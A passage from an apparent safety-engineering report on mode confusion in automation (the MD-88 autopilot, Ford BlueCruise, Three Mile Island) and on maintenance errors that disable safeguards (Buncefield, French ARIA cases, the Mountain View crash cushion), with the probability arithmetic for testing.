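Computer scientists can search a design for potential mode confusion before anyone uses it. They describe the automation as a state machine, which is a list of states and a set of rules for how each event moves the system from one state to another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the user's mental model as a second state machine and feeds both machines the same events. Confusion is possible if some sequence of events takes the two machines from their starting states to a pair of states that differ on something that matters.

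Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched to a "capture" mode, which flies the curve that levels the aircraft off, and disarmed the altitude limit because capture mode had replaced it. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That cancelled capture mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

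Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simple mental model in which the altitude limit, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot switches it off. The mental model agrees with the autopilot if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off whenever the limit is armed or the autopilot is in capture mode, and only then.

| Event | Climb mode | Limit armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
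| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot sets a climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

A model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

Bredereke and Lankenau argue that the automation can differ from the user's mental model as long as it does only what the model allows and does not refuse anything the model requires. Formally, every sequence of events that the automation can produce must also be possible in the mental model, and after each sequence the automation may refuse only those events that the model allows it to refuse. This definition allows for users who know that they cannot predict exactly what will happen. Someone who dials a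 number expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, so neither is a surprise, but they would be surprised if their own phone began to ring.

They also compare the mental model with what the user can perceive, since people learn about events only through their senses. They count only differences that affect safety, so a harmless surprise is not a mode confusion. In one of their small examples, the machine and the mental model diverge at the second input, but the user sees nothing odd until the fourth. For investigators, this means that the action that exposes a confusion may come long after the event that caused it.

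### Design causes

Bredereke and Lankenau list six design features that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her group had linked to mode confusion: ambiguous displays, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes that the user did not command, poor feedback, limits on the user's authority and unintended side effects. The MD-88 autopilot had at least three of them. It entered capture mode by itself, setting a climb rate removed the altitude limit as a side effect, and the only sign of the danger was a small display window changing from "ALT" to blank.

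Process control has uncommanded changes too. At the British chemical plant described earlier, the computer froze all its settings without a command from the operators. Cruise control in cars is a familiar example of inconsistent behaviour. Pressing the brake pedal normally switches it off, but pressing the accelerator overrides it only while the pedal is held down.

Researchers disagree about how much design is to blame for mode confusion. Rushby has argued that most of the surprises in the literature come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Hourizi and Johnson object that people also look for signs that confirm the mode they already expect and overlook the rest. If they are right, a correct display is not always enough, because a pilot who is sure that the limit is armed may not look at the window.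 The disagreement matters most for designs that depend on a small icon, and less for the MD-88, where changing the logic would remove the problem whether or not the pilot looked.

### The modes of Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, the Level 2 system in the two fatal Ford crashes, has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. The hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has mapped and only up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates beyond that, the system switches itself to hands-required mode, which works up to 113 mph. The braking of the adaptive cruise control changes at a different speed, as the NTSB describes. On a mapped motorway, with hands-free mode on to begin with, the logic is:

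| Speed | Hands | Slower vehicle ahead | Stopped vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 65 mph | May be off the wheel | Car slows | Car slows if the sensors are certain enough |
| 65 to 80 mph | May be off the wheel | Car slows | Cruise control does not respond |
| Above 80 mph | Must be on the wheel | Car slows | Cruise control does not respond |

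The BlueCruise dashboard display has one icon for hands-free mode and another for hands-required mode, so the icon changes at 80 mph but not at 65. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, two states are different modes if the system's future behaviour may differ between them in a way that matters for safety. By that standard, hands-free mode is two modes with the same icon. Drivers can also turn automatic emergency braking on or off and choose whether the cruise control takes account of speed limits. Two BlueCruise modes, two speed ranges and these two settings make 16 combinations.

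A sensible driver could easily form the wrong mental model. The following sequence is hypothetical, but every step follows from Ford's logic.

| Event | What the driver concludes | What the cruise control will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 60 mph, the car slows for a stopped vehicle | It slows for stopped vehicles | Slow for them, if certain enough |
| The driver sets the speed to 70 mph | Nothing has changed | Ignore vehicles never detected moving |
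| At 70 mph, the traffic ahead brakes to a halt and the car slows | It still slows for stopped vehicles | Ignore vehicles never detected moving |
| At 70 mph, a broken-down car comes into view | It will slow | Not slow |

The driver's mental model goes wrong at the second step. The third step seems to confirm it, because the sensors had detected the stopped vehicles while they were still moving. At the fourth step, a stopped car looks much the same to the driver as it did at the third, and the dashboard doesn't show whether the sensors have ever detected it moving.

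Reading the manual would not have helped much, because it omitted the 65 mph limit and described the collision warning and emergency braking as able to detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. Emergency braking is a separate function and might still act at the fourth step. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect radar and camera systems of this generation to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions such as high speed and darkness.

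Ford set the limit because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle at long range, and unnecessary hard braking at 75 mph endangers the traffic behind. But drivers had no way of knowing when the limit applied.

The change at 80 mph is less dangerous because the car goes on steering. A driver who speeds up to overtake might not realise that the system now requires hands on the wheel. In hands-required mode, the first warning normally comes after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel, and at 80 mph the car covers more than 500 metres in that time. The warning can come sooner, however. On the San Antonio trip, the driver twice received a hands-on-wheel alert as the system changed from hands-free to hands-required mode, and both times the car detected his hands within two seconds.

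The NTSB did not attribute either fatal crash to mode confusion, and it thought the San Antonio driver understood what the system could and could not do. He could not have learned about the 65 mph limit from the manual, so he may not have known about it. Knowing would have helped little, because he was barely looking at the road.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of confusion about a plant's state occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, mentioned earlier for its misleading lamp. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened automatically. Seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough that the control system cut the power holding the valve open, but the valve stuck open instead of closing.

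The lamp on the control panel was lit when the valve had power and dark when it did not. It therefore went out on time:

| Command to the valve | Actual position | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Open | On |
| Close | Closed | Off |
| Close | Stuck open | Off |

The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was shut, a natural reading that had been correct whenever the valve worked. Cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve in the same pipe. By then the reactor core was severely damaged.

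Other instruments could have shown the operators that the valve was open. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve reached 285°F (141°C), and an emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators discounted the reading because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and they were used to high temperatures there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the panel, out of the operators' sight.

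### A start-up with the interlock bypassed

Mode confusion is a particular risk during start-ups because much of the plant is temporarily in an unusual state. In August 2008, workers at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a unit after a long shutdown in which the company had installed a new control system. The unit included a vessel for breaking down waste that contained the pesticide methomyl. Workers were supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before adding the waste, and an interlock blocked the waste until they had done so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that they had overridden the interlock and added waste without these preparations. The methomyl built up and decomposed, and the vessel exploded, killing two employees.

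Whoever bypassed the interlock knew about it, so this was not purely a case of mode confusion. The CSB put much of the blame on a premature start-up, with equipment checks unfinished and operators inadequately trained on the new system. But a bypass gives a safeguard a second mode in which it does nothing. Anyone who comes on shift later and assumes the interlock still works has the wrong mental model of the plant, and the process will look normal until the interlock is needed.

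### How often drivers misjudge the mode

There is good evidence that drivers lose track of what their car is doing, but little on how often. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites research in which up to a third of drivers had at some stage forgotten whether their adaptive cruise control was on. Because this figure counts everyone who had ever forgotten, it could be this high even if forgetting is rare. A driver who forgets on one trip in 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of forgetting at least once in 400 trips.

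On-road studies have mostly been small. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study of level-2 automated vehicle technology*, observed 21 people driving a partly automated car in ordinary motorway traffic and found situations in which drivers mistook the level of automation. Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and concluded that the system did not properly support drivers in their new role of monitoring it. Novakazi and colleagues (2025) describe drivers who believed that a level of automation was off when it was on. They also report that drivers find it much harder to tell which mode is active when a car offers several levels. This makes cars that combine Level 2 with Level 3 a particular worry, because the driver must watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level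 3.

Some drivers know which system is on but misjudge what kind of system it is. The NTSB cites a survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent depending on the manufacturer, although all had the same legal and technical role. VDA, the German car industry association, lists mode confusion among the concerns about hands-free Level 2 driving, including the fear that drivers will no longer be aware of their role.

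The strongest evidence from accidents comes from 111 Autopilot crashes, 24 per cent of those NHTSA classified, in which drivers had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. In Teslas of that period, turning the wheel firmly could cancel the steering but leave the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. The files record what drivers did to the wheel but not what they believed, so some may have realised at once that the steering was off and had too little time to react.

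### The accelerator in Katy

Overriding one function of a car while the rest of the automation stays on creates a mixed state that is easy to misunderstand. A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 involved such an override, though it is too early to say whether anybody was confused. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. Data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside.

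An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on, but that the NTSB's findings suggested the software was not to blame. The driver's statement is compatible with the NTSB's data because the system can be engaged while the driver's foot controls the speed. After a crash like this, investigators therefore need to know who or what was controlling the speed, steering and brakes at each moment, rather than just whether the automation was on.

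The NTSB has not said why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which also happens in cars with no automation, or he may have meant to accelerate. This would be mode confusion only if he wrongly believed the car would still do something for him, such as brake or turn at the junction. When the NTSB released these facts in July 2026, it had not determined the probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own inquiry.

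### Seven cases

In the 2025 comparison of 60 accidents, mode confusion was about equally common in the two fields, occurring in 4 of the 30 process accidents and 3 of the 30 driving accidents. This may be because mode confusion depends on hidden states and poor feedback, which occur in both control rooms and cars, whereas maintenance errors depend on having equipment that wears out and passive monitoring depends on how much the person has to do. The differences between the fields could also cancel out. A plant has far more modes than a car, along with bypasses and start-up procedures, but its operators are trained and often have time to notice a mistake, while a driver may know the car's modes only from the icons.

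Seven cases are too few to test this explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of accidents caused by mode confusion runs from about 5 to 30 per cent in process control and from about 3 to 26 per cent in driving. The 4-to-3 split is also consistent with mode confusion causing four times as large a share of accidents in driving as in process control, or nine times as large a share in process control as in driving.

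The label is also unusually hard to apply. A coder has to know both the state of the automation and what the person believed about it. The car may not have recorded the automation's state, and only the person involved can report what they believed, often after an injury or with a lawyer present. Coders who lack this information will probably choose a label that is easier to apply, such as human error or over-reliance. Mode confusion may therefore be more common in both fields than the table suggests, and NHTSA's 111 crashes support this for cars.

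### Fewer modes and honest displays

The surest remedy is to have fewer modes. Ford could limit hands-free driving to 65 mph so that the icon changed at the same speed as the braking. Drivers would then be unable to use a feature they had paid for on faster roads, and they would still need to be told how braking changes above 65 mph in hands-required mode. Plants need manual control, but they can have fewer ways of bypassing an interlock and can make each bypass expire at the end of a shift.

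Where a mode has to stay, the display should show what the equipment is actually doing. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear regulators required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. In a chemical plant, a sensor on an ordinary valve can likewise report its position, and an alarm can sound if the valve has not moved a few seconds after the command. Bredereke and Lankenau also cite the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who suggest showing how future conditions may change the mode, and using sound or touch so that people notice the message even if they are looking elsewhere. In the Ford, a message at 65 mph that the cruise control no longer slows for stopped vehicles would follow the first suggestion.

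Designers can also look for causes of mode confusion before releasing a system. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) use a structured hazard analysis for this in *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion*. Analysts examine what state each controller, human or automatic, assumes the process is in, and write requirements that remove the sources of confusion. The analysis can cover training and organisation as well as software, but it depends on the analysts thinking of the right scenario. Model checking covers every sequence of events, but only within a much narrower description of the system.

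Rushby's results show the value of exhaustive search, which took no more than a quarter of a second per run. He first tried to repair the MD-88 design with a change proposed by Leveson and Everett Palmer, which kept the altitude limit armed until the aircraft had levelled off. The checker found that this change introduced a new problem, because pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the limit without the pilot expecting it. Leveson and Palmer had examined the design by hand and did not report this problem, though they had warned that their change might have side effects. Rushby reversed that part of the change and ran the checker again. It found that if the pilot pressed the arming button a second time to cancel the limit when the autopilot was already in capture mode, the aircraft would still level off. After he made the button do nothing in capture mode, the checker examined all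 seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

He then tested a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about the limit at any moment. Mismatches appeared everywhere. He next added a light that was on exactly when the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. This removed the mismatches at the moments that mattered. The light made a perfect memory unnecessary only if the pilot always checked it, so Hourizi and Johnson's objection still applies.

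Bredereke and Lankenau applied their version to Rolland, an electric wheelchair that steers round obstacles by itself. Its designers had already dealt with one uncommanded mode change. A user who kept the joystick still would have come out of a detour going in a new direction, so the designers made the wheelchair return to its original heading. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describes subtler problems that the checker found. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings out and may come close to something behind the user's head. The automation then changes speed or direction to avoid a collision the user cannot see coming. Users could also feel the wheelchair react before they noticed the cause, because their senses work at different speeds. A third problem was that the wheels straightened whenever the speed command was zero, which could mislead a user judging whether the wheelchair could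 get round a tight bend.

These results apply to simplified descriptions. Rushby did not know whether his version matched the real autopilot, and the mental model in such a study is an informed guess about what users believe. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states, so size is less of an obstacle than it might seem, but the method leaves out workload and the difficulty of remembering the right model under pressure. Shaikh and Krishnan, who modelled a tired driver together with adaptive cruise control, point out that any failure their kind of checker finds is a real failure of the model, but that finding none rules out failures only within the number of steps searched.

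A modern car is also hard to describe because its braking depends on how certain its sensor readings are, and no designer can list that state by state. The description can instead say that the car may or may not slow for a stopped vehicle. The matching mental model is that the driver can never count on the car to slow for a stopped vehicle, at any speed. Ford could put that in the manual in one sentence, and a driver who believed it could not be surprised at 65 mph when the car failed to slow. But each time the car did slow, the driver would have a little more reason to stop believing it.

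## Maintenance and inspection errors

Someone who understands a machine well and watches it closely can still be harmed by a part that failed unnoticed weeks earlier. Safeguards are especially prone to such latent faults. Operators usually notice when a control loop stops working because it runs all day, but a high-level trip may do nothing for years, so a failed one looks the same as a working one until the tank overfills. Plants therefore test their safeguards, but a technician can disable a safeguard while testing it.

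### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a level switch develops hidden failures at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. The probability that the switch is dead t hours after a test is about λt, as long as that number is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. The tank could overfill at any point in between, so the average is what matters:

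average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

With λ at 2 failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.009, or one failure in 114 demands. Engineers grade safety instrumented functions by this probability. Safety integrity level 2 covers 0.001 to 0.01, and level 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1, so this switch just qualifies for level 2.

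If the technician forgets to reconnect the switch after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the switch stays disconnected for that whole interval. This adds 0.01 to the average probability of failure on demand, bringing it to about 0.019, or one failure in 53 demands. The function then drops to safety integrity level 1.

Testing more often does not solve this:

| Time between tests | Hidden failures (λT/2) | Left disabled after a test | Total | Level |
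| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.0175 | 0.01 | 0.0275 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 0.01 | 0.0188 | 1 |
| 3 months | 0.0022 | 0.01 | 0.0122 | 1 |
| 1 month | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.0107 | 1 |

Testing the switch monthly rather than yearly gives the technician 12 times as many chances to leave it disabled, but each mistake lasts a twelfth as long. The expected time out of service is the same, so testing more often cannot bring the total below 0.01 unless the technician also makes fewer mistakes per test.

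The calculation assumes that mistakes happen at random and that the next test corrects them. A technician who misunderstands the device will make the same mistake every time, so the second term could approach 1.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot, north of London, supplied fuel to the capital and south-east England. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, reports that the tank's automatic gauge stuck at 3.05 the next morning, so the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The gauge also fed three alarms, called "user", "high" and "high-high", so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves,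 but it also failed.

By 5.37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the tank's roof. A cloud of vapour spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

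The high-level switch was only 17 months old. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it lifted a weight, and this triggered the switch. A lever on the outside let technicians test the alarm circuit without filling the tank:

| Lever position | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Raised | Sets off the alarm circuit, as a rising lid would |
| Horizontal | Switch works normally |
| Lowered | Switch cannot detect a high level |

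The lever's lowered position was useful only in tanks where the switch was meant to detect a low level. TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but did not explain this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After a test, they left the lever lowered or free to fall. A technician could therefore raise the lever, set off the alarm, record a pass and leave the switch disabled. According to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not.

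The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. That is nearly 3,000 times the failure rate in the example above. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called Motherwell, whose staff never established the cause. None of the 14 failures appeared in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

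When a gauge is this unreliable, the switch above it has to act often. If one sticking in ten had happened during a delivery that would otherwise have overfilled the tank, the switch would have had to act about five times a year. Even if it failed only one time in 53, the tank would have overflowed about once every 11 years.

The eight supervisors had also come to use the alarms as a normal part of filling, each in their own way. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and, when storage was short, the "high-high" alarm too. Written procedures did not say when this was acceptable. Someone who waits for an alarm before acting has no reason to study the level beforehand, so if the gauge sticks and no alarm sounds, the tank appears to have spare capacity. The single screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or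 near the back of a stack of four others.

The best clue would have been a mismatch between inflow and level. At 550 cubic metres an hour, nearly 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank between 3.05 and 5.37, while the gauge did not move. But staff elsewhere controlled that pipeline, and the supervisors had no display of its flow. They did not know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, but the depot had not upgraded.

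The supervisors did not blindly trust their equipment. They brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one asked for a back-up high-level switch. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. Managers had less excuse, because it was known at the site in early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. A busy neighbouring tank had no working switch for at least nine months. The Competent Authority concluded that the gauge's failings had increased dependence on the switch, and that the disabled switch had increased reliance on the gauge.

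### Dirt, drift and missing parts

Smaller accidents of this kind are common in the French ARIA database. The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy studied 345 accidents involving sensors in four heavily automated industries. In 57 per cent, the plant had a sensor that failed or misled people, and in the rest it lacked a suitable one. Of the cases in the chemical and pharmaceutical industry where analysts knew why a sensor had malfunctioned, 34 per cent were caused by fouling, clogging or jamming, 21 per cent by bad weather and 14 per cent by corrosion. Installation errors, bypasses and loss of power or another utility accounted for about 10 per cent each.

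Fouling can disable a safeguard and its back-up together. At a plastics factory in 2000, one probe in a cooling-water basin was supposed to open a refill valve when the water was low, and a second to raise an alarm if the level became very low. Both probes were vibrating blades in the same dirty water, and both fouled. A reactor lost its cooling, and the plant lost 65 tonnes of polymer.

Drift is harder to notice because the instrument still gives a believable reading. At another French plant in 2007, scales under a storage tank indicated 132 tonnes, below the tank's 150-tonne capacity. Pressure alarms sounded repeatedly, but the control-room staff trusted the scales, which nobody had checked for six years. A vent pipe burst and released a chemical that forms hydrogen chloride in air. In a 2001 survey of French factories, over 70 per cent chose how often to calibrate sensors from their own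 experience, which is a poor guide because factories that rarely check their sensors find few errors. Only 3 per cent followed the supplier's interval, and nearly 7 per cent calibrated a sensor only after it had caused trouble.

Plants sometimes restart equipment with a part missing. In August 2009, workers at a chemical plant removed a pressure transmitter from an ammonia refrigeration circuit for repair. The transmitter both regulated the pressure at 13 bar and triggered the protection at 14 bar. The workshop restarted the next morning without it. Pressure rose until a relief valve released 200 kilograms of ammonia, and 300 employees had to leave. A separate sensor for the 14 bar protection would have left the plant with some protection if it had stayed in place.

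The ministry's chapter on control and maintenance covers the computers and displays that process the readings. Poor maintenance of this equipment mainly leads to component failures, but it can also deprive operators of information. At a power station in September 2011, both oil monitors in a discharge channel had been out of order for a week when fuel oil leaked towards the sea. The control room detected nothing, and the morning shift found the oil by looking at the water. BARPI's *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels* (2020), a later study by the office that runs ARIA, covers valves and other actuators and reports that recent accidents still support the earlier conclusions.

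### A work light in a drum

Maintenance can also leave a fault in the production equipment itself. On 14 July 2023, explosions and fires at a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, released more than 31,000 pounds (14 tonnes) of toxic ethylene oxide, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on the 2023 Explosion* (2026). Firehouse's *Plant Blast in Plaquemine, LA, 'Should Have Never Happened,' Feds Rule* reports that the cause was a work light left inside a reflux drum during maintenance that May. The board also found that the design of some equipment, and Dow's procedures for clearing pipelines of hazardous chemicals, worsened the accident.

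The light stayed in the drum for about two months. A routine test of alarms and trips would not have found it, because they could all have worked perfectly with the light inside. Before closing the drum, workers could have found the light by inspecting the inside or counting the tools they had taken out.

Other maintenance errors cause harm immediately. In October 2024, contractors at a refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened the wrong flange on a pipe containing pressurised hydrogen sulphide, and two of them died (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release*, 2026). The interval between tests does not affect this kind of accident, though a count of maintenance errors would include it.

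### Maintenance's share of process accidents

Published estimates of how often maintenance contributes to accidents vary widely. Okoh and Haugen (2014), in *A study of maintenance-related major accident cases in the 21st century*, reviewed 183 major accidents in the United States and Europe and linked 80 of them to maintenance. The most common immediate cause, found in half of the cases, was a lack of maintenance on safeguards, which they call barriers. Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents*, re-read 17 public investigations of serious incidents, nearly all in the Norwegian petroleum industry. The original investigators had named maintenance as a contributing factor in 10 of the incidents, but Metcalfe and colleagues found that it contributed to all 17.

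| Source | Sample | Maintenance share | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 30 accidents | 23% | Maintenance is the single label |
| Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy | 314 root causes | About 25% | One of several possible causes |
| Okoh and Haugen | 183 accidents | 44% | Any link to maintenance |
| Metcalfe and colleagues, original findings | 17 incidents | 59% | Investigators named it as a factor |
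| Metcalfe and colleagues, re-reading | 17 incidents | 100% | Includes goals, planning and analysis |

Most of the spread comes from definitions. In the Norwegian re-reading, faulty goals or requirements for maintenance contributed to 16 incidents, while the physical work contributed to only one or two (the paper gives both numbers). A definition that includes setting goals covers almost any accident in which equipment failed. The 44 per cent figure is probably the most useful for major accidents, because it comes from a review of 183 of them that allowed each accident to have several causes. It is nearly double the share in the 2025 comparison, which allowed only one cause per accident.

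### The crash cushion at Mountain View

Drivers also depend on road maintenance. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot on a motorway in Mountain View, California, steered into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. A crash cushion, a metal structure that collapses on impact to slow a car gradually, had protected the barrier until another car crushed the cushion 11 days earlier.

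A cushion lengthens the distance over which the car stops. The average deceleration from speed v over distance d is v²/2d. At 71 mph (31.7 metres per second), a car that stops in 1 metre undergoes about 51 times the acceleration of gravity. If a cushion adds 4 metres, the figure falls to about 10. These distances are illustrative, but the earlier crash suggests how well the cushion could protect a driver. A Toyota Prius hit the intact cushion at over 75 mph, and the driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta.

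The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) traces the delay in replacing the crash cushion. Highway patrol officers attended the Prius crash on 12 March but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department. Two Caltrans workers noticed it on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade. The local depot had no spare cushion, a neighbouring depot had reserved its two spares for other sites, and storms kept crews busy. Caltrans replaced the cushion on 26 March, although its policy required repair within a week.

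According to the records, in the three years before the Tesla crash the cushion was out of service for at least 84 days in autumn 2015, about 60 days or more in early 2017, and 11 days in March 2018. That is at least 155 days out of 1,096, a rough probability of failure on demand of 14 per cent, which is too high even for safety integrity level 1. Vehicles hit the cushion at least five times in those years. One of those crashes, in November 2015, was fatal, and the cushion was also awaiting repair at the time.

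Unlike a disabled level switch, the crushed cushion was visible to everyone who drove past, but the people who could repair it did not know about the damage for 8 of the 14 days. California has since arranged for contractors who can repair such hardware within 48 hours of notification, according to the NTSB's full report. If Caltrans had learned of each of five hits immediately and repaired the cushion in two days each time, the cushion would have been out of service for less than 1 per cent of the three years. Caltrans is also looking into devices that would report an impact electronically.

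The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the limits of Autopilot and to a driver who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The damaged cushion did not cause the crash, but the agency found that it made his injuries more severe. A coder limited to one label would probably choose over-reliance or passive monitoring, so the maintenance failure would not be counted.

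### Why so few cases in cars?

The 2025 comparison attributed seven process accidents and one driving accident to maintenance or inspection. Wen and colleagues also classified the role people played in each accident, and people had a maintenance role in nine process accidents and three driving accidents. This gap is proportionally smaller, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Some of the original gap may therefore come from how the accidents were labelled.

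Age could plausibly explain the rest. In the four Tesla crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019, three cars were about one model year old and the fourth was about four. Cars that new have had little time to corrode or miss a service. The Buncefield depot, by contrast, had operated since the late 1960s. If age is the main reason, maintenance failures should become more common as partly automated cars pass to second and third owners.

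Plants also have far more equipment to maintain than cars do. A typical site in the French survey had over 2,000 sensors. If each developed hidden failures at the rate in the earlier example, the site would have about 35 a year. A car with 20 such sensors, driven for 400 hours a year, would have about one every 60 years. Car sensors must endure vibration, stones and road salt, so their failure rate may be higher. But few cars have anything like a separate safety trip that a technician must disconnect, test and reconnect.

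The Norwegian study supports the idea that investigators overlook maintenance. None of the eight oil companies surveyed had incident database categories that covered all of maintenance, and most believed that poor maintenance contributed little to dangerous situations. Police reports on car crashes are unlikely to be more complete, given that the oil industry has long experience of inspections. A frontal collision can also destroy the sensor investigators would need to examine. However, the Mountain View investigators did look closely at the road, the sunlight and the cushion's repair history, so investigators overlooking maintenance cannot explain every missing case.

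Some maintenance faults may be classified as software defects. At Mountain View, the line on one side of the paved triangle was worn and faded where the Tesla left its lane. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost track of the lane or followed a stronger line on the other side. The NTSB attributed the error to the limits of the vision software, which is reasonable because a human driver could still see the lines. But a car that steers by lane markings also depends on road maintenance. Caltrans repainted the lines after the crash.

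These explanations could all be partly true, and eight cases are too few to distinguish between them. Without the case list, outsiders cannot tell which driving accident was labelled as maintenance.

### Misaligned and dirty sensors

If a repairer refits a car's forward camera or radar so that it points θ degrees to one side, and nobody recalibrates it, an object at distance D appears displaced sideways by D × tan θ. Even a 1-degree error shifts an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres. The lanes at Mountain View were 3.5 to 3.9 metres wide, so a stopped car in the middle of the lane could appear to be on the line beside it. The driver would see nothing wrong, and the system might work normally in light traffic, where the vehicles ahead are close.

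The Mountain View Tesla was serviced from 6 to 12 March, less than two weeks before the crash, but the service probably neither caused the steering fault, for example by disturbing a camera, nor fixed it. Data from the car suggest that it made the same leftward steering error near the same place on 27 February and again on 19 March. The driver corrected it both times.

Dirt is easier to detect than misalignment, because it changes the camera's picture. Tesla's published information warned that Autosteer might not work properly if something blocked the camera's view through the windscreen. In a Level 2 car, a driver who notices the problem can clean the glass or take over. A driverless car has to detect a blocked sensor itself and stop safely.

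A driverless taxi company maintains its own cars and can clean and check them whenever they return to the depot, which few private owners would do. But its technicians can also introduce faults. If they leave a sensor misaligned after one service in 1,000, and only the next service corrects it, a fleet of 2,000 cars will have two misaligned cars on average, however often the company services them. A faulty procedure is worse because it could affect every car at once, whereas private owners who use different garages are less likely to share the same mistake.

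### Remedies

Independent checks after a test reduce mistakes that more frequent testing cannot prevent. If a second person catches nine in ten of the switches left disabled, the second term in the earlier example falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The total with yearly tests is then just under 0.01, which restores level 2. But the checker must know what to look for. Two Motherwell technicians who both thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device would have approved a switch with no padlock.

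Making the mistake impossible is better still. After Buncefield, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tanks.

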